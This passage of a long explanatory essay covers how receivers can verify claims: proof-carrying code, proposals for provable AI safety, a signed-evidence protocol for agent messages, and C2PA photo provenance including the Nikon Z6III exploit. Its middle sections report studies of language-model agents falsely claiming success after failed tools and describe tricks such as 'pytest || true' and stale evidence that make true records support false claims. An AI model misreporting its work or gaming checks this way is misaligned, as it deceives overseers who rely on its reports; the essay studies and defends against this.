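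Errors in the logical rules are another risk. Necula admitted choosing the arithmetic axioms "a bit haphazardly", adding more as the need arose. In ordinary arithmetic, x + 8 − 8 always equals x, but a 64-bit processor wraps round to 0 after 2⁶⁴ − 1, so the rule holds for machine arithmetic only if x fits in a register. Necula and Lee's rule included that restriction. Without it, setting x to 2⁶⁴ would give 2⁶⁴ = 0, and anyone could use that false equation to prove any program safe, as with 50 = 100 in the refund example. SpecialJ, a proof-carrying system for Java programs, later turned out to have a bug that bore on the soundness of its logic.

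Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues, in *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, proved a condition generator sound with the prover Isabelle/HOL, so the receiver can trust Isabelle instead of reading the generator. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, used no generator. They instead defined in logic what each processor instruction does and had the sender prove safety directly from those definitions.

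Their trusted base had fewer than 2,700 lines of code, compared with 50,000 to 200,000 for the Java systems they compared it with. They also cite a rate of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early Java-enabled browsers. At that rate, 2,700 lines would contain about one such bug, although a small program written to be inspected should have fewer.

Most of those lines are the specification, which takes up 1,865. Of these, 1,465 describe how the processor encodes instructions and what the instructions do, so this description is the largest part of what the receiver trusts. Appel and colleagues had to include it because an accurate checker is useless if it checks the wrong theorem.

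That description is also incomplete. Necula and Lee left out the processor's cache, timing and interrupts because a full account would have been too complex to trust. A filter with a valid proof reads only what it is allowed to read, but it could still reveal information through how long it takes to run.

In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues searched for bugs in three distributed systems (programs that run across several machines) that their developers had formally verified. They traced the bugs they found to the specifications, the verification tools and assumptions about the surrounding system. The packet filter could fail in the same three ways. The policy might omit a rule, the generator might have a bug, or someone might change the network code so that it sometimes passes on a 60-byte packet, when the proof assumes at least 64. In that last case, the filter would read past the end of the packet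 even though its proof was still valid. Developers have had nine years to improve on those systems, so the study is weak evidence of how common such bugs are now. But better proofs can't remove the third kind, because the fault is in an assumption the proof relies on.

### From programs to the physical world

In 2023 Max Tegmark of MIT and Steve Omohundro proposed extending the same idea to powerful AI systems. Even if people cannot trust such a system, they could require it to prove that each program, hardware design or plan of action it delivers meets their requirements. A small trusted checker would reject anything without a valid proof. Examples from this line of work include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that provably stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time.

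*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) divides schemes for guaranteeing an AI system's safety into three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a guarantee, which anyone can audit, that the system meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes. The guarantee may be a proof that harm never happens or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

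For a self-driving car, the specification might limit the chance of hitting a pedestrian in a year of driving. The world model would cover the grip of the tyres on a wet road and how suddenly people step off the kerb. Without it, a proof could show which commands the car sends to its brakes, but not whether the car stops in time. Dalrymple and colleagues also want the model to include every future effect that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. For example, a model that understates the strength of the car's brakes is wrong, but the error makes the guarantee safer.

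Advocates of safety proofs argue that tests alone are not enough because conditions change. A car may drive a million miles without a failure, and then other drivers may learn that it always gives way and start cutting in front of it. This is a good objection to tests, but it applies equally to a world model built from how people drove last year.

### The dispute over provable safety

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that such guarantees are out of reach for the most serious threats. Like Fetzer, he held that proofs apply only to symbols, and he added that the best models of physical systems are approximations. He gave the example of the Perseverance rover, whose engineers used a formal tool to show that the landing software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk in one analysis. On those figures,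 perfect software would lower the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

Dickson argued that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating it in a human body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even a perfect model needs measurements to start from, and in 2024 researchers finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dickson also asked how a buyer would know that a DNA synthesiser is the machine described in the proof, with no hidden changes to its circuits.

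Omohundro had two main replies. He argued that nobody needs to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that proofs are possible. He also argued that the physics is known, since the Standard Model of particle physics and general relativity together cover everything in ordinary human experience, and each branch of engineering uses tested models based on them. Later that month, Omohundro wrote in *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics* (2024) that he had encountered a lot of misunderstanding about how physics, experiments and engineering models fit together, and that he planned a document to clear it up. Jobst Heitzig replied in the same thread that one can only prove things about a model. Since all models are somewhat wrong, he found it unclear what such a proof would guarantee.

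The point about design answers part of Dickson's case well. It works for proof-carrying code, where the sender adds a test or removes a loop until the proof succeeds. It also works for some hardware, because manufacturers build a processor to match a written description, so the description is a good model of the processor. But nobody designed viruses or pedestrians to be verifiable. A programmer who likes proof-carrying code made a related point in the debate. One can prove that a program never runs two motors against each other, but proving that it never sets off an unknown bug in someone else's server would require a description of every server it might reach.

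The reply about physics doesn't answer Dickson's objection, at least for living things. Knowing the laws that govern every atom in a body doesn't reveal where the atoms are, and no computer could follow them all. Engineers instead use simpler models suited to one kind of problem, such as the flow of air over a wing, and trust them because they have measured how well they work. Dalrymple and colleagues cite the history of bridges in support of their approach. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. This shows that models can make things much safer without being proved correct.

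Critics and defenders of safety proofs for DNA synthesis were partly discussing different claims. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the widely used program-testing library Hypothesis, criticises the demand that a synthesiser prove its output safe for humans. He thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson criticised much the same demand. A defender replied that the proposal required only that the machine be unable to make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of known sequences, a program can compare each order with the list, and a proof that it always does so is realistic. But someone still has to vouch for the list, and a dangerous sequence that isn't on it would pass the check.

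Hatfield-Dodds's more general objection is that a world model replaces the problem of showing that the AI system is safe with the problem of showing that the world model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what might go wrong and why. He also doubts that a verifier could check the AI system, because even a small AI model has billions of numerical parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle.

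He is right that the problem has moved, but moving it can help. Proof-carrying code also replaced the question of whether a filter is safe with the question of whether a description of the processor is right. The second question is better because engineers can test one description thoroughly and then use it for thousands of programs. A world model is worth building if people can check it more easily than the original claim, or if many claims can share it. A model of a factory robot's arm may pass that test, but a model of everything a strand of DNA can do in a human body is harder to check than the safety of any one strand.

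Later developments support Omohundro more on proofs than on models. In 2024 he reported that several experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at human PhD level by 2026. Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*, note that Anthropic released a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean this September, which built partly on an existing human project. They also find that AI is still weaker at choosing definitions than at writing proofs. So far people have formalised only selected parts of physics.

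Their simplest example shows how a premise about the world enters a proof. They define a particle in Lean as a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, and then prove that its kinetic energy, ½mv², is never negative. Lean accepts the proof, but ½mv² doesn't give the kinetic energy of an object moving close to the speed of light. Formalising a result can still expose bad premises. Researchers who formalised a stability condition from a widely cited 2006 particle physics paper found that it missed some edge cases.

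### What a doubtful model does to a guarantee

Suppose B receives a proof that a machine will cause serious harm with a probability of at most one in a million over a year. B also has some doubt about the world model. Call the model adequate if it is close enough to reality for the proved limit to hold in the real world, even if it is wrong in harmless ways. By the rules of probability,

P(harm) = P(harm, given an adequate model) × P(model adequate) + P(harm, given an inadequate model) × P(model inadequate).

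No probability is greater than 1, so replacing the second and third terms on the right with 1 can only make the total larger. This gives a simple limit:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, given an adequate model) + P(model inadequate).

If B thinks there is a 1% chance that the model is inadequate, the limit is 0.000001 + 0.01 = 0.010001, or about 1%, and a better proof would hardly lower it.

| Proved limit on harm | Chance of an inadequate model | Limit on harm overall |
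|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.010001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.010000001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.001001 |

The limit is a worst case because it assumes that an inadequate model always causes harm. If B has reason to think that an inadequate model would cause harm only once in a thousand times, perhaps because the machine has a separate emergency stop, the estimate falls to about 0.000011, or one in 91,000. That may be good enough, but it is still 11 times the proved figure.

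The one-in-a-hundred chance that the model is inadequate has to come from outside the proof. Hume would have B estimate it from how often similar models have failed. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a hundred are inadequate, B would need a record of about 300 comparable models with no failures. B would need about three million to be equally confident of fewer than one in a million. Nobody has such a record for models of human bodies or city traffic, so a track record can't support a claim that the overall risk is one in a million.

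Heitzig doubts that probabilities are a suitable way to describe human behaviour or one-off catastrophes, and suggests planning for the worst case instead. B could require the guarantee to hold in every model it considers plausible. This would protect B against choosing the wrong one of these models, but not against all of them being wrong.

Adding a second safeguard may help less than it appears to. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times and their failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times. But if their designers relied on the same model of the road, one mistake in it can defeat both. The mistake can also affect every car that uses the model. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, a one in a hundred chance of a bad model means a one in a hundred chance that all 1,000 have the same fault, rather than ten bad cars that the owner could find and repair one at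 a time.

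## Messages that carry signed records of what an agent did

"The refund tests passed" is a claim about an event. A proof can't establish that the event happened, so B needs other evidence, but often it gets only the sender's own report. Several research groups have measured how often language-model agents make false reports of this kind.

### How often agents report things that did not happen

In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six language models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, for example because a test runner had crashed or an attachment was missing. With ordinary instructions, 22.8 per cent of the responses claimed a success that hadn't happened. The rate was 34 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Terra. But most of the false claims came from prompts that pressed for one, so B shouldn't expect a rate of 22.8 per cent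 in everyday work. Among the three models tested first, the rate was 85 per cent when the user demanded a choice between fixed answers and close to zero when the request was neutral.

Tool failures are more dangerous when the tool returns no error. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, by having it look up facts such as a bank balance with a tool that never returned a usable answer. In 14.1 per cent of cases, the model stated a value it had no basis for or gave a false excuse. It did so 45.3 per cent of the time when the tool's reply was marked "ok" but the value was blacked out, and never when the reply carried an error status.

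Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared what agents told customers in 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with what was in the database. The agents failed in 1,730 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those, or 36 per cent. B can use this as a rough value for q in Bayes' rule, the chance that a sender reports success when there was none. The likelihood ratio of a success report would then be at most 1/0.356, or about 2.8, if agents reported every real success. That is slightly worse than the 3.3 invented for A earlier. Among individual models, GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13 per cent of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79 per cent, so the ratio is at most 7.7 for the first and 1.3 for the second.

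The software around a model can also cause false reports. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) found that agents reported tool results without running any tool in up to 42.5 per cent of runs, depending on the model. This was largely because the test software let a model write a tool request and a final answer together, then ended the run before the tool started. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' claims with logs of their actions and, in one setting, found a contradiction in 13 of 33 runs.

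Better instructions reduce the problem a lot. When Zhu and colleagues required each response to list its status, evidence, limitations and next action, false claims of success fell to 0.8 per cent. Sethi and colleagues got a similar improvement by adding one sentence that made the model state whether the lookup had worked. But B can't see what instructions A received, and instructions wouldn't restrain an agent that an attacker controls. Asking another model to read A's transcript is also a poor substitute. Advani tried five models as judges, and the best scored 0.64 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages.

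### Why a signature does not help

A signature identifies the key that signed a message, but here the signing agent's word is in doubt. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, points out that a lying agent can sign its lie. An honest agent will also sign a false claim if it has misread a result or fallen for a prompt injection, which is text planted in a web page or email that a model follows as if it were an instruction.

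A signature may even make a false claim seem more credible. Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, tested a coding agent that had to choose between two software packages. One publisher's description included a false statement about the rival package, such as that its developers had frozen it. The agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 trials. With a valid signature attached, it still did so in 69 of 72, and in half of its replies it cited the signature as a reason to believe the statement.

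Louck and colleagues propose checking whether a speaker is entitled to make claims about a subject. A publisher may describe its own package, but not declare a competitor's package dead. When they used this rule to screen packages, it stopped 130 of 131 otherwise successful attacks and changed none of 348 honest choices. The rule doesn't help B with the refund, because A's claim to have run the tests is about A's own actions, which A is entitled to describe.

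### How Proof-Carrying Messages work

Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), appeared in October 2026. It takes its name from proof-carrying code, but its "proofs" are signed records of events. The main idea is that someone other than the agent should write down what the agent did. Suppose A wants B to refund $120 on order 81:

1. Before A uses a tool, it must ask a separate program called the attesting signer, which A can't control. The signer allows the call, refuses it or asks a person, and records the decision in a log that A can't write to.
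2. For calls that matter, a separate executor runs the tool and reports the result directly to the signer, which adds it to the log.
3. A writes its message to B and attaches the log records that support each claim. The signer adds the time and a one-time number, then signs the whole message as coming from A's current run. A never holds a signing key.
4. B checks the signature and the records with the signer's public key, which it already has. It doesn't need to contact anyone, and the check takes about a millisecond.

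The one-time number prevents replay, in which someone captures a valid refund request and sends it again. B stores recent numbers and refuses any message that repeats one. It also refuses messages that are too old or were signed before B last restarted with an empty memory.

A PCM message can also carry a grant, a signed record that a named person has approved a kind of request within set limits. For example, Alice might approve refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour. If she allows A to delegate, A can ask the signer for a grant for another agent, but only with the same limits or tighter ones.

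### Checking one record without seeing the whole log

B needs to know that a record A sends really is in the signer's log. PCM uses a Merkle tree for this, a structure that combines the hashes of many records into a single hash. Suppose the log contains four records:

- r0: Alice approves the refund.
- r1: The refund tests pass.
- r2: A edits the refund program.
- r3: The refund tests fail.

The signer computes a hash for each record, h0 to h3. It then hashes these in pairs, and hashes the two results together:

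h01 = H(h0, h1)
h23 = H(h2, h3)
root = H(h01, h23)

It signs the root along with the number of records, four. This signed note is a checkpoint.

To show that r1 is in the log, A sends B the record r1, the hashes h0 and h23, and the checkpoint. B computes h1 from r1, combines it with h0 to get h01, and combines that with h23 to get the root. If the result matches the signed root, r1 is in the log exactly as A sent it. If A had altered one character of r1, h1 and everything B computed from it would be different. To cheat, A would need a different record with the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find one for the hash function PCM uses.

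This inclusion proof needed two hashes. Each doubling of the log adds only one more, so a log with a million records needs 20.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, introduced logs of this kind. A dishonest operator can keep two versions of such a log and show them to different people. Outside parties called witnesses can guard against this by countersigning a checkpoint only if it is consistent with every earlier one they have seen. PCM supports witnesses but doesn't require them.

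### Proven, unproven and failed

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log, but not that the record is true. Suppose A runs the tests itself and tells the signer that they passed. The signer logs A's report, and A can produce a valid inclusion proof for it, even though the only evidence that the tests passed is A's own claim.

PCM therefore distinguishes results the agent reported from results an executor reported. The signer marks each record according to who sent it. Agent A can write "from the executor" in its own report, but the receiver reads only the signer's mark. Ghosh took the principle from software supply chains, where the machine that builds a program, rather than the build's own steps, should produce the record of how it was built.

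B gives each claim one of three results:

| Result | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Proven | A valid record from someone other than the agent establishes the claim |
| Unproven | There is no evidence, only the agent's own report, or evidence of something less, such as an attempt to reach a server |
| Failed | The claim is malformed, its evidence doesn't check out, or no record supports it |

B rejects the whole message if any claim fails. If no claim fails but some are unproven, B can accept the message and treat the unproven claims as testimony. B therefore doesn't treat an honest sender without records as a liar. When Ghosh removed the evidence from 60 honest messages, B flagged all 60 as unproven and rejected none.

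### True records that support false claims

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what a record shows. Programmers run Python tests with a command called `pytest`, which reports success if the tests pass. A could instead ask the executor to run

`pytest || true`

The symbol `||` means "if that fails, run the next command", and the command `true` does nothing except report success. The whole line therefore succeeds even if every test fails. The executor accurately records that the command succeeded, and A uses that record to claim that the tests passed.

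PCM fails any such claim, with or without evidence. It accepts only a single plain command that starts with one of 42 listed test programs. This doesn't guarantee that useful tests ran, because `go test -run NONE` is a plain test command that succeeds without running any tests. B has to keep its own list of the test commands it accepts.

Approvals can mislead in a similar way, because an agent chooses the names of its own calls. A could give the name "refund-81-approved" to a harmless request to read a file, then ask Alice to approve it. After she does, A can truthfully say that Alice approved "refund-81-approved". Under an early draft of PCM, that claim counted as proven. The current version requires three linked records: Alice's answer, the signer's question to her, and the signer's record of the call she was asked about. B can then see that she approved reading a file.

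B must also check that the approval covers the present request. In Ghosh's first round of tests, a receiver that relied on PCM's verdict accepted Alice's approval of a $5 refund as support for a $50 one. The protocol now lets the sender claim that an approval covers the request, and B checks that claim against the tool and the amount, or against the grant that Alice approved.

Another error arose because programs can read the same internet address differently. Some take the leading zero in 0127.0.0.1 to mean that 0127 is in base 8, which makes the address 87.0.0.1, while macOS reads it as 127.0.0.1. The executor contacted 127.0.0.1, but PCM wrongly counted A as having proved contact with 87.0.0.1. PCM now treats addresses written in this form as unproven.

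### Ghosh's test of the protocol

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages, 712 of them lies of 16 kinds. The messages came from real runs, in which test suites passed or failed and programs wrote files and fetched pages, so the labels reflect what happened. PCM rejected 626 of the lies, flagged 76 as unproven and accepted 10.

For comparison, Ghosh modelled what six existing protocols let a receiver check. The baseline was plain A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's protocol for passing messages between agents. It gives the receiver no way to check a claim.

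| Protocol | What the receiver can check | Lies accepted, out of 712 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | Nothing about the claim | 712 |
| A2A with a signed agent card | Who published the agent's description | 712 |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 |
| RFC 9421 with replay checks | The sender's signature, and whether the message is a repeat | 682 |
| SCITT | Whether a signed statement is in a public or private log | 550 |
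| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Whether a person authorised the purchase | 509 |
| AP2 (Agent Payments Protocol) | Whether a person authorised the purchase | 504 |
| AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 together | All of their checks | 365 |
| PCM | Records from someone other than the sender | 10 |

The SCITT result is the most useful of these because it shows that a log isn't enough without a rule for deciding whether a record supports a particular claim. SCITT is a standard for logging signed statements, mainly about software, and it uses the same kind of log as PCM. It caught 162 lies, all through faults in the evidence, such as edited records. But it has no rule for matching records to claims, so a sender can attach a genuine record of one event to a claim about another.

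The comparison with the payment protocols is less informative because AP2 and Verifiable Intent are designed to show that someone authorised a purchase, while 450 of the 712 lies are about tests, servers and files. The protocols caught most of the lies about authority. Ghosh's best estimate is that AP2 would actually accept about 553 lies, because the model rejected some messages only for lacking details that the dataset didn't include.

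All of these figures come from Ghosh, PCM's author, who also built the benchmark, chose the kinds of lies and modelled the rival protocols from their specifications without running their software. In the first full run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Ghosh then fixed the faults behind 13 of these, added more messages and ran the test again, which gave the result of 10. The first run's rate, about 3.3 per cent, is probably a better guide to how PCM would handle lies that Ghosh hadn't anticipated. Since the code and benchmark are public, someone else could test this with a new set of lies.

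PCM also missed two targets that Ghosh had set in advance, which were to accept no lies and to prove at least 99 per cent of honest claims that had proper records. It proved 76 of 78 such claims, or 97.4 per cent. In the other two, the agent claimed to have reached a web server that replied "404", meaning that the page didn't exist. The agent had reached the server, but the log recorded only that the request had failed.

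If B ignored the flags and acted on every message that PCM didn't reject, it would act on 86 lies, or 12 per cent, including the 76 that were flagged. If B acted only on full acceptances, it wouldn't act on 14 of the 83 honest messages in the test. Twelve of those 14 cited a real approval but didn't include an instruction for PCM to check that the approval covered the request.

### Why all ten errors were stale evidence

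In the four-record log, the tests passed in r1, A then edited the program, and the tests failed in r3. A sends B only r1 and claims that the tests passed. The signature and inclusion proof are valid, and the executor did report that result. The later failure is in the log, but for the last two records B receives only their combined hash, h23. B can tell that these records exist but can't recover their contents from the hash. A could hide even their existence by using an older checkpoint, from when the log had only two records.

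Five of the ten accepted lies were of this kind. In the other five, a program wrote a file twice, and the sender cited the first version. A PCM claim means only that something happened at some point, so all ten claims were true in that narrow sense. Ghosh had described this gap in the specification before running the test. But Ghosh had also listed such messages as lies in advance, and kept to that list.

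An agent can rely on stale evidence without meaning to deceive anyone. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) checked whether coding agents that marked their work as verified had run a relevant check after their last change to the code. Under two versions of the experiment, 22 and 32 of 510 runs were marked "verified" without support. An AI assistant reviewed the runs, so the counts are rough, but stale evidence seems to be a fairly ordinary fault.

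How much weight B should give to PCM depends on how many of the false claims B receives are stale. In the benchmark, PCM fully accepted 69 of 83 honest messages and 10 of 712 lies, a likelihood ratio of about 59. But it accepted all ten stale claims. If half of the false claims B receives are stale, PCM will accept at least half of the false claims, and the ratio will fall below 2. That is lower than the ratio of 3.3 for B's word-of-mouth evidence from A in the earlier example.

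B can partly protect itself by refusing evidence that is more than a few minutes old, or that predates the last change to the program, if it knows when that was. For a file, B can hash the copy it holds and compare the result with the hash in the claim. If they match, the file has not changed since that hash was taken.

Ghosh has also designed two additions for a later version. One would make A send all its records, from the test run through its latest action, linked so that A can't leave one out. That would reveal r3, but not a failure recorded in another agent's run. The other would have the executor record which version of the program it tested, so B could compare that with the version it is about to use. This suits B better, since B needs to know whether this program works, and when the tests ran matters only because the program may have changed since then.

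### What B still has to trust

PCM moves B's trust from the agent to the signer. Anyone who steals the signer's key can forge messages from any agent, forge approvals from Alice and sign a false log. Witnesses can expose a false log, but they don't countersign messages or grants. B also relies on the executor to report honestly and to record each tool under the right name. If an executor recorded a web request as a command-line tool, a successful request could pass as proof that tests had passed.

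It also matters who runs the signer. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a company whose agent renews a cloud service. The cloud provider sees a valid request, but not what the employee asked the agent to do. The company can supply a log, but it controls that log and has an interest in its contents. If the company runs the PCM signer as well as the agent, the provider has some protection against a faulty agent but none against a dishonest company. Ghosh mentions another design, Notarized Agents, in which the service that an agent calls signs a receipt. The record then comes from an outside party, but the design works only if the service cooperates.

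Li and Xia also stress that a valid signature doesn't show that the evidence is complete. In PCM the sender chooses which records to reveal. This protects privacy, since A can prove one call without disclosing the rest of its work. But it also means B can't use PCM to establish that something didn't happen, such as that no other agent has already refunded order 81. B would have to check the payment records for that.

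PCM can check only four types of claim so far: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a server, and that it wrote a file. A claim such as "this is the cheapest supplier" still rests on the sender's word. Even a fresh and genuine test result may be weak evidence that the work is right, because tests can detect only the faults that someone wrote them to detect. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) found no clear link between a passing final test run and fewer "silent misses", errors that coding agents don't flag.

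### Running the work again

B could ignore A's records and repeat the work, as june.kim's essay *Verifiable Knowledge* recommends. The essay proposes that every claim should come with a test that another agent can repeat. It compares a stored result to a cached copy, which is fine to use as long as someone can recompute it. The essay reports no experiments, but the argument is sound for test results. If B reruns the tests on the program it is about to use, it doesn't have to trust A or the signer, and the result can't be out of date.

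B can't check every claim by repeating what A did. B can't rerun Alice's approval, and a web page may have changed since A read it. Repeating a payment to see whether it works would pay the customer twice. Running A's code exposes B to whatever that code does, so B needs an isolated machine. Some tests give different results on different runs, so failing one doesn't prove that A lied.

Cost is the other obstacle, but B doesn't have to recheck everything. Suppose A falsifies a share q of a large number of claims, and B picks k of them at random to rerun. The chance that any one pick is true is 1 − q. The chance that all k are true, so that B finds nothing wrong, is (1 − q) multiplied by itself k times. The chance that B catches at least one false claim is therefore

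1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If A falsifies 5 per cent of its claims, q is 0.05. The chance that none of B's 59 checks finds a false claim is (0.95)⁵⁹, or about 0.048, so B has a 95 per cent chance of catching A.

| Share of claims falsified | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

When the share q is small, the number of checks is roughly 3/q. The same formula gives the record of about 300 world models needed to rule out a failure rate of one in a hundred.

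The formula assumes that a rerun always exposes a false claim. If reruns expose only four in five false claims, B needs 74 checks instead of 59. When A makes a small number of claims, B needs fewer checks because it never checks the same claim twice. If A makes 100 claims and five are false, 45 checks are enough.

Random checks are likely to miss a rare false claim, even an expensive one. If A sends 1,000 true claims about small refunds and one false claim about a large refund, 59 random checks have only a 6 per cent chance of finding it. B should therefore recheck every large claim and sample the small ones. It should choose the sample after A has sent its claims, so that A can't limit its false claims to those B won't check.

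B can check the records on every message and rerun the tests for a random sample. If the tests take ten minutes, 59 reruns take almost ten hours, while checking the PCM evidence on 59 messages takes less than a second. The reruns test the signer and the executor as well as A. If the log contains a pass from the executor but B's rerun fails on the same version of the program, either the test is unreliable or something B trusted has gone wrong.

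## Photographs with signed provenance records

Suppose the customer wants a refund because a vase arrived broken, and A forwards a photograph of the pieces. B can't repeat the opening of the parcel as it could rerun a software test, but it can check whether the photograph carries a record of where it came from.

The best-known standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an alliance of technology and media companies. A camera or editing program that follows the standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to the image file.

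### How a camera builds the record

The standard's specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, describes the parts of a manifest. For the photograph of the vase, the camera would go through these steps:

1. It writes a set of statements, such as the camera model, the time, and that the camera created the image. C2PA calls these assertions.
2. It computes a hash of the image and adds it as another assertion, which ties the record to the image.
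3. If the image was made from earlier ones, it adds links to them. C2PA calls the earlier images ingredients, and they may have manifests of their own.
4. It lists the hashes of all the assertions and signs the list with its private key.
5. It adds a certificate that identifies the key's holder. The certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's list of approved issuers.

If the customer crops the photograph, the old hash no longer matches. A compatible editing program therefore creates a second manifest that contains a new hash, records the crop and links to the original as an ingredient. C2PA advises programs to do this only at significant moments, such as when the user exports the finished image, because signing takes effort and may require an online service.

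The hash can't cover the whole file, because the file contains the manifest, and the manifest contains the hash. The program therefore skips the bytes that hold the manifest, as imgkey's *hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) analysed version 2.2 of the standard and found that the skipped range lets attackers make alterations that nobody can detect.

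### What B's software can verify

When B opens the photograph, its software can run the checks in the order that C2PA gives:

1. Find the most recent manifest and its signed list.
2. Check the signature against the certificate.
3. Check the time-stamp, a signed note from an outside service that the signature existed at a certain time.
4. Check whether the issuer has revoked the certificate.
5. Compare the hash of each assertion with the signed list.
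6. Check the manifests of any ingredients.
7. Recompute the hash of the image and compare it with the one in the manifest.

The time-stamp lets B confirm, even years after the camera's certificate expires, that the camera signed the photograph while the certificate was valid. Golaszewski and colleagues also found that an attacker can alter the time-stamp, because the signing and checking programs don't have to agree on it.

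If every check succeeds, B knows which key signed the statements, but not whether they are true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) also describes attacks in which someone removes a manifest and signs a new one containing different statements.

Stripping out the manifest and adding nothing is even easier. Social media platforms do this to genuine photographs on upload, so a missing manifest is weak evidence of a fake. Suppose 5 per cent of the genuine photographs that reach the shop have a valid manifest, compared with 0.1 per cent of the fakes. A valid manifest then has a likelihood ratio of 0.05/0.001, or 50, in favour of a genuine photograph. The ratio for a missing manifest is 0.95/0.999, or about 0.95, which should barely change B's mind. If 99 per cent of genuine photographs had manifests, the ratio for a missing one would be about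 0.01, and B should be very suspicious.

### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025, in firmware version 2.00. The photographer Adam Horshack soon found a way round it, which Nikon Rumors published on 3 September in *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025).

Horshack owned two Z6IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) describes what he did:

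1. With the non-signing camera, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!" and saved it as a raw file, the camera's unprocessed image format.
2. He moved the memory card to the signing camera.
3. He turned on the multiple exposure mode, which overlays two pictures, and chose the raw file as the first.
4. He took the second picture with the lens cap on, which gave a black frame.

The combined picture contained only the graphic from the first camera, but the second camera signed it. An online checking tool then accepted it as an authentic photograph.

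Horshack had found an ordinary camera feature that let an outside image reach the signing software. He hadn't broken the cryptography or stolen a key. The trusted base for a signed photograph therefore includes every feature that can pass an outside image to that software, much as B's trust in a message log extends to whatever the signer accepts as an executor's report.

He later showed that the picture didn't need to come from a camera. He used Google's Gemini to generate an image of a pug flying an airliner, encoded it in Nikon's raw format and inserted it into a genuine raw file from his second camera. The signing camera accepted this file too.

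PetaPixel suggested that the camera should refuse unsigned files in this mode, or stop signing multiple exposures. The camera could instead list the overlaid file as an ingredient with no manifest. The record would then be accurate, and B could see that part of the picture came from an unknown source.

### Why withdrawing the certificates was not enough

PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported on 5 September that Nikon had suspended the service. Later that month, Nikon told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since launch, and that they could no longer use the credentials on their photographs as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice* reproduces the email.

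This also affected honest photographers. When a thief steals a key, a timestamp can sometimes separate signatures made before the theft from those made after it. But the Z6III had this flaw from the first day of the service, so there was no earlier period when signatures were safe.

The suspension also didn't stop every camera from signing pictures. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. Someone who wanted to sign fakes could therefore keep doing so by not connecting the camera.

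The other problem was that the checking tools could look up whether an issuer had revoked a certificate, but didn't by default. When Horshack turned this check on, his fakes failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to turn it on by default, which Nikon couldn't do itself. Golaszewski and colleagues later found the same weakness in C2PA's policies, which allow software to accept signatures from certificates known to be compromised.

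In May 2026, DOCMA's *Canon führt Authentizitätssystem für Pressefotografen ein* described Nikon as still working on such functions. What Digital Camera's *Nikon Z6 lll gets shooting boost* lists the changes in the Z6III's October 2026 firmware. The return of signing isn't among them, and Nikon doesn't appear to have announced it elsewhere.

Golaszewski and colleagues say that version 2.3 of C2PA adopted some of their recommendations. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) adds that certificates can now indicate how secure the signing device is, so B could give less weight to signatures from poorly protected devices. That might not have helped with the Z6III, because the attack worked even though the key was secure.

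### True records of misleading pictures

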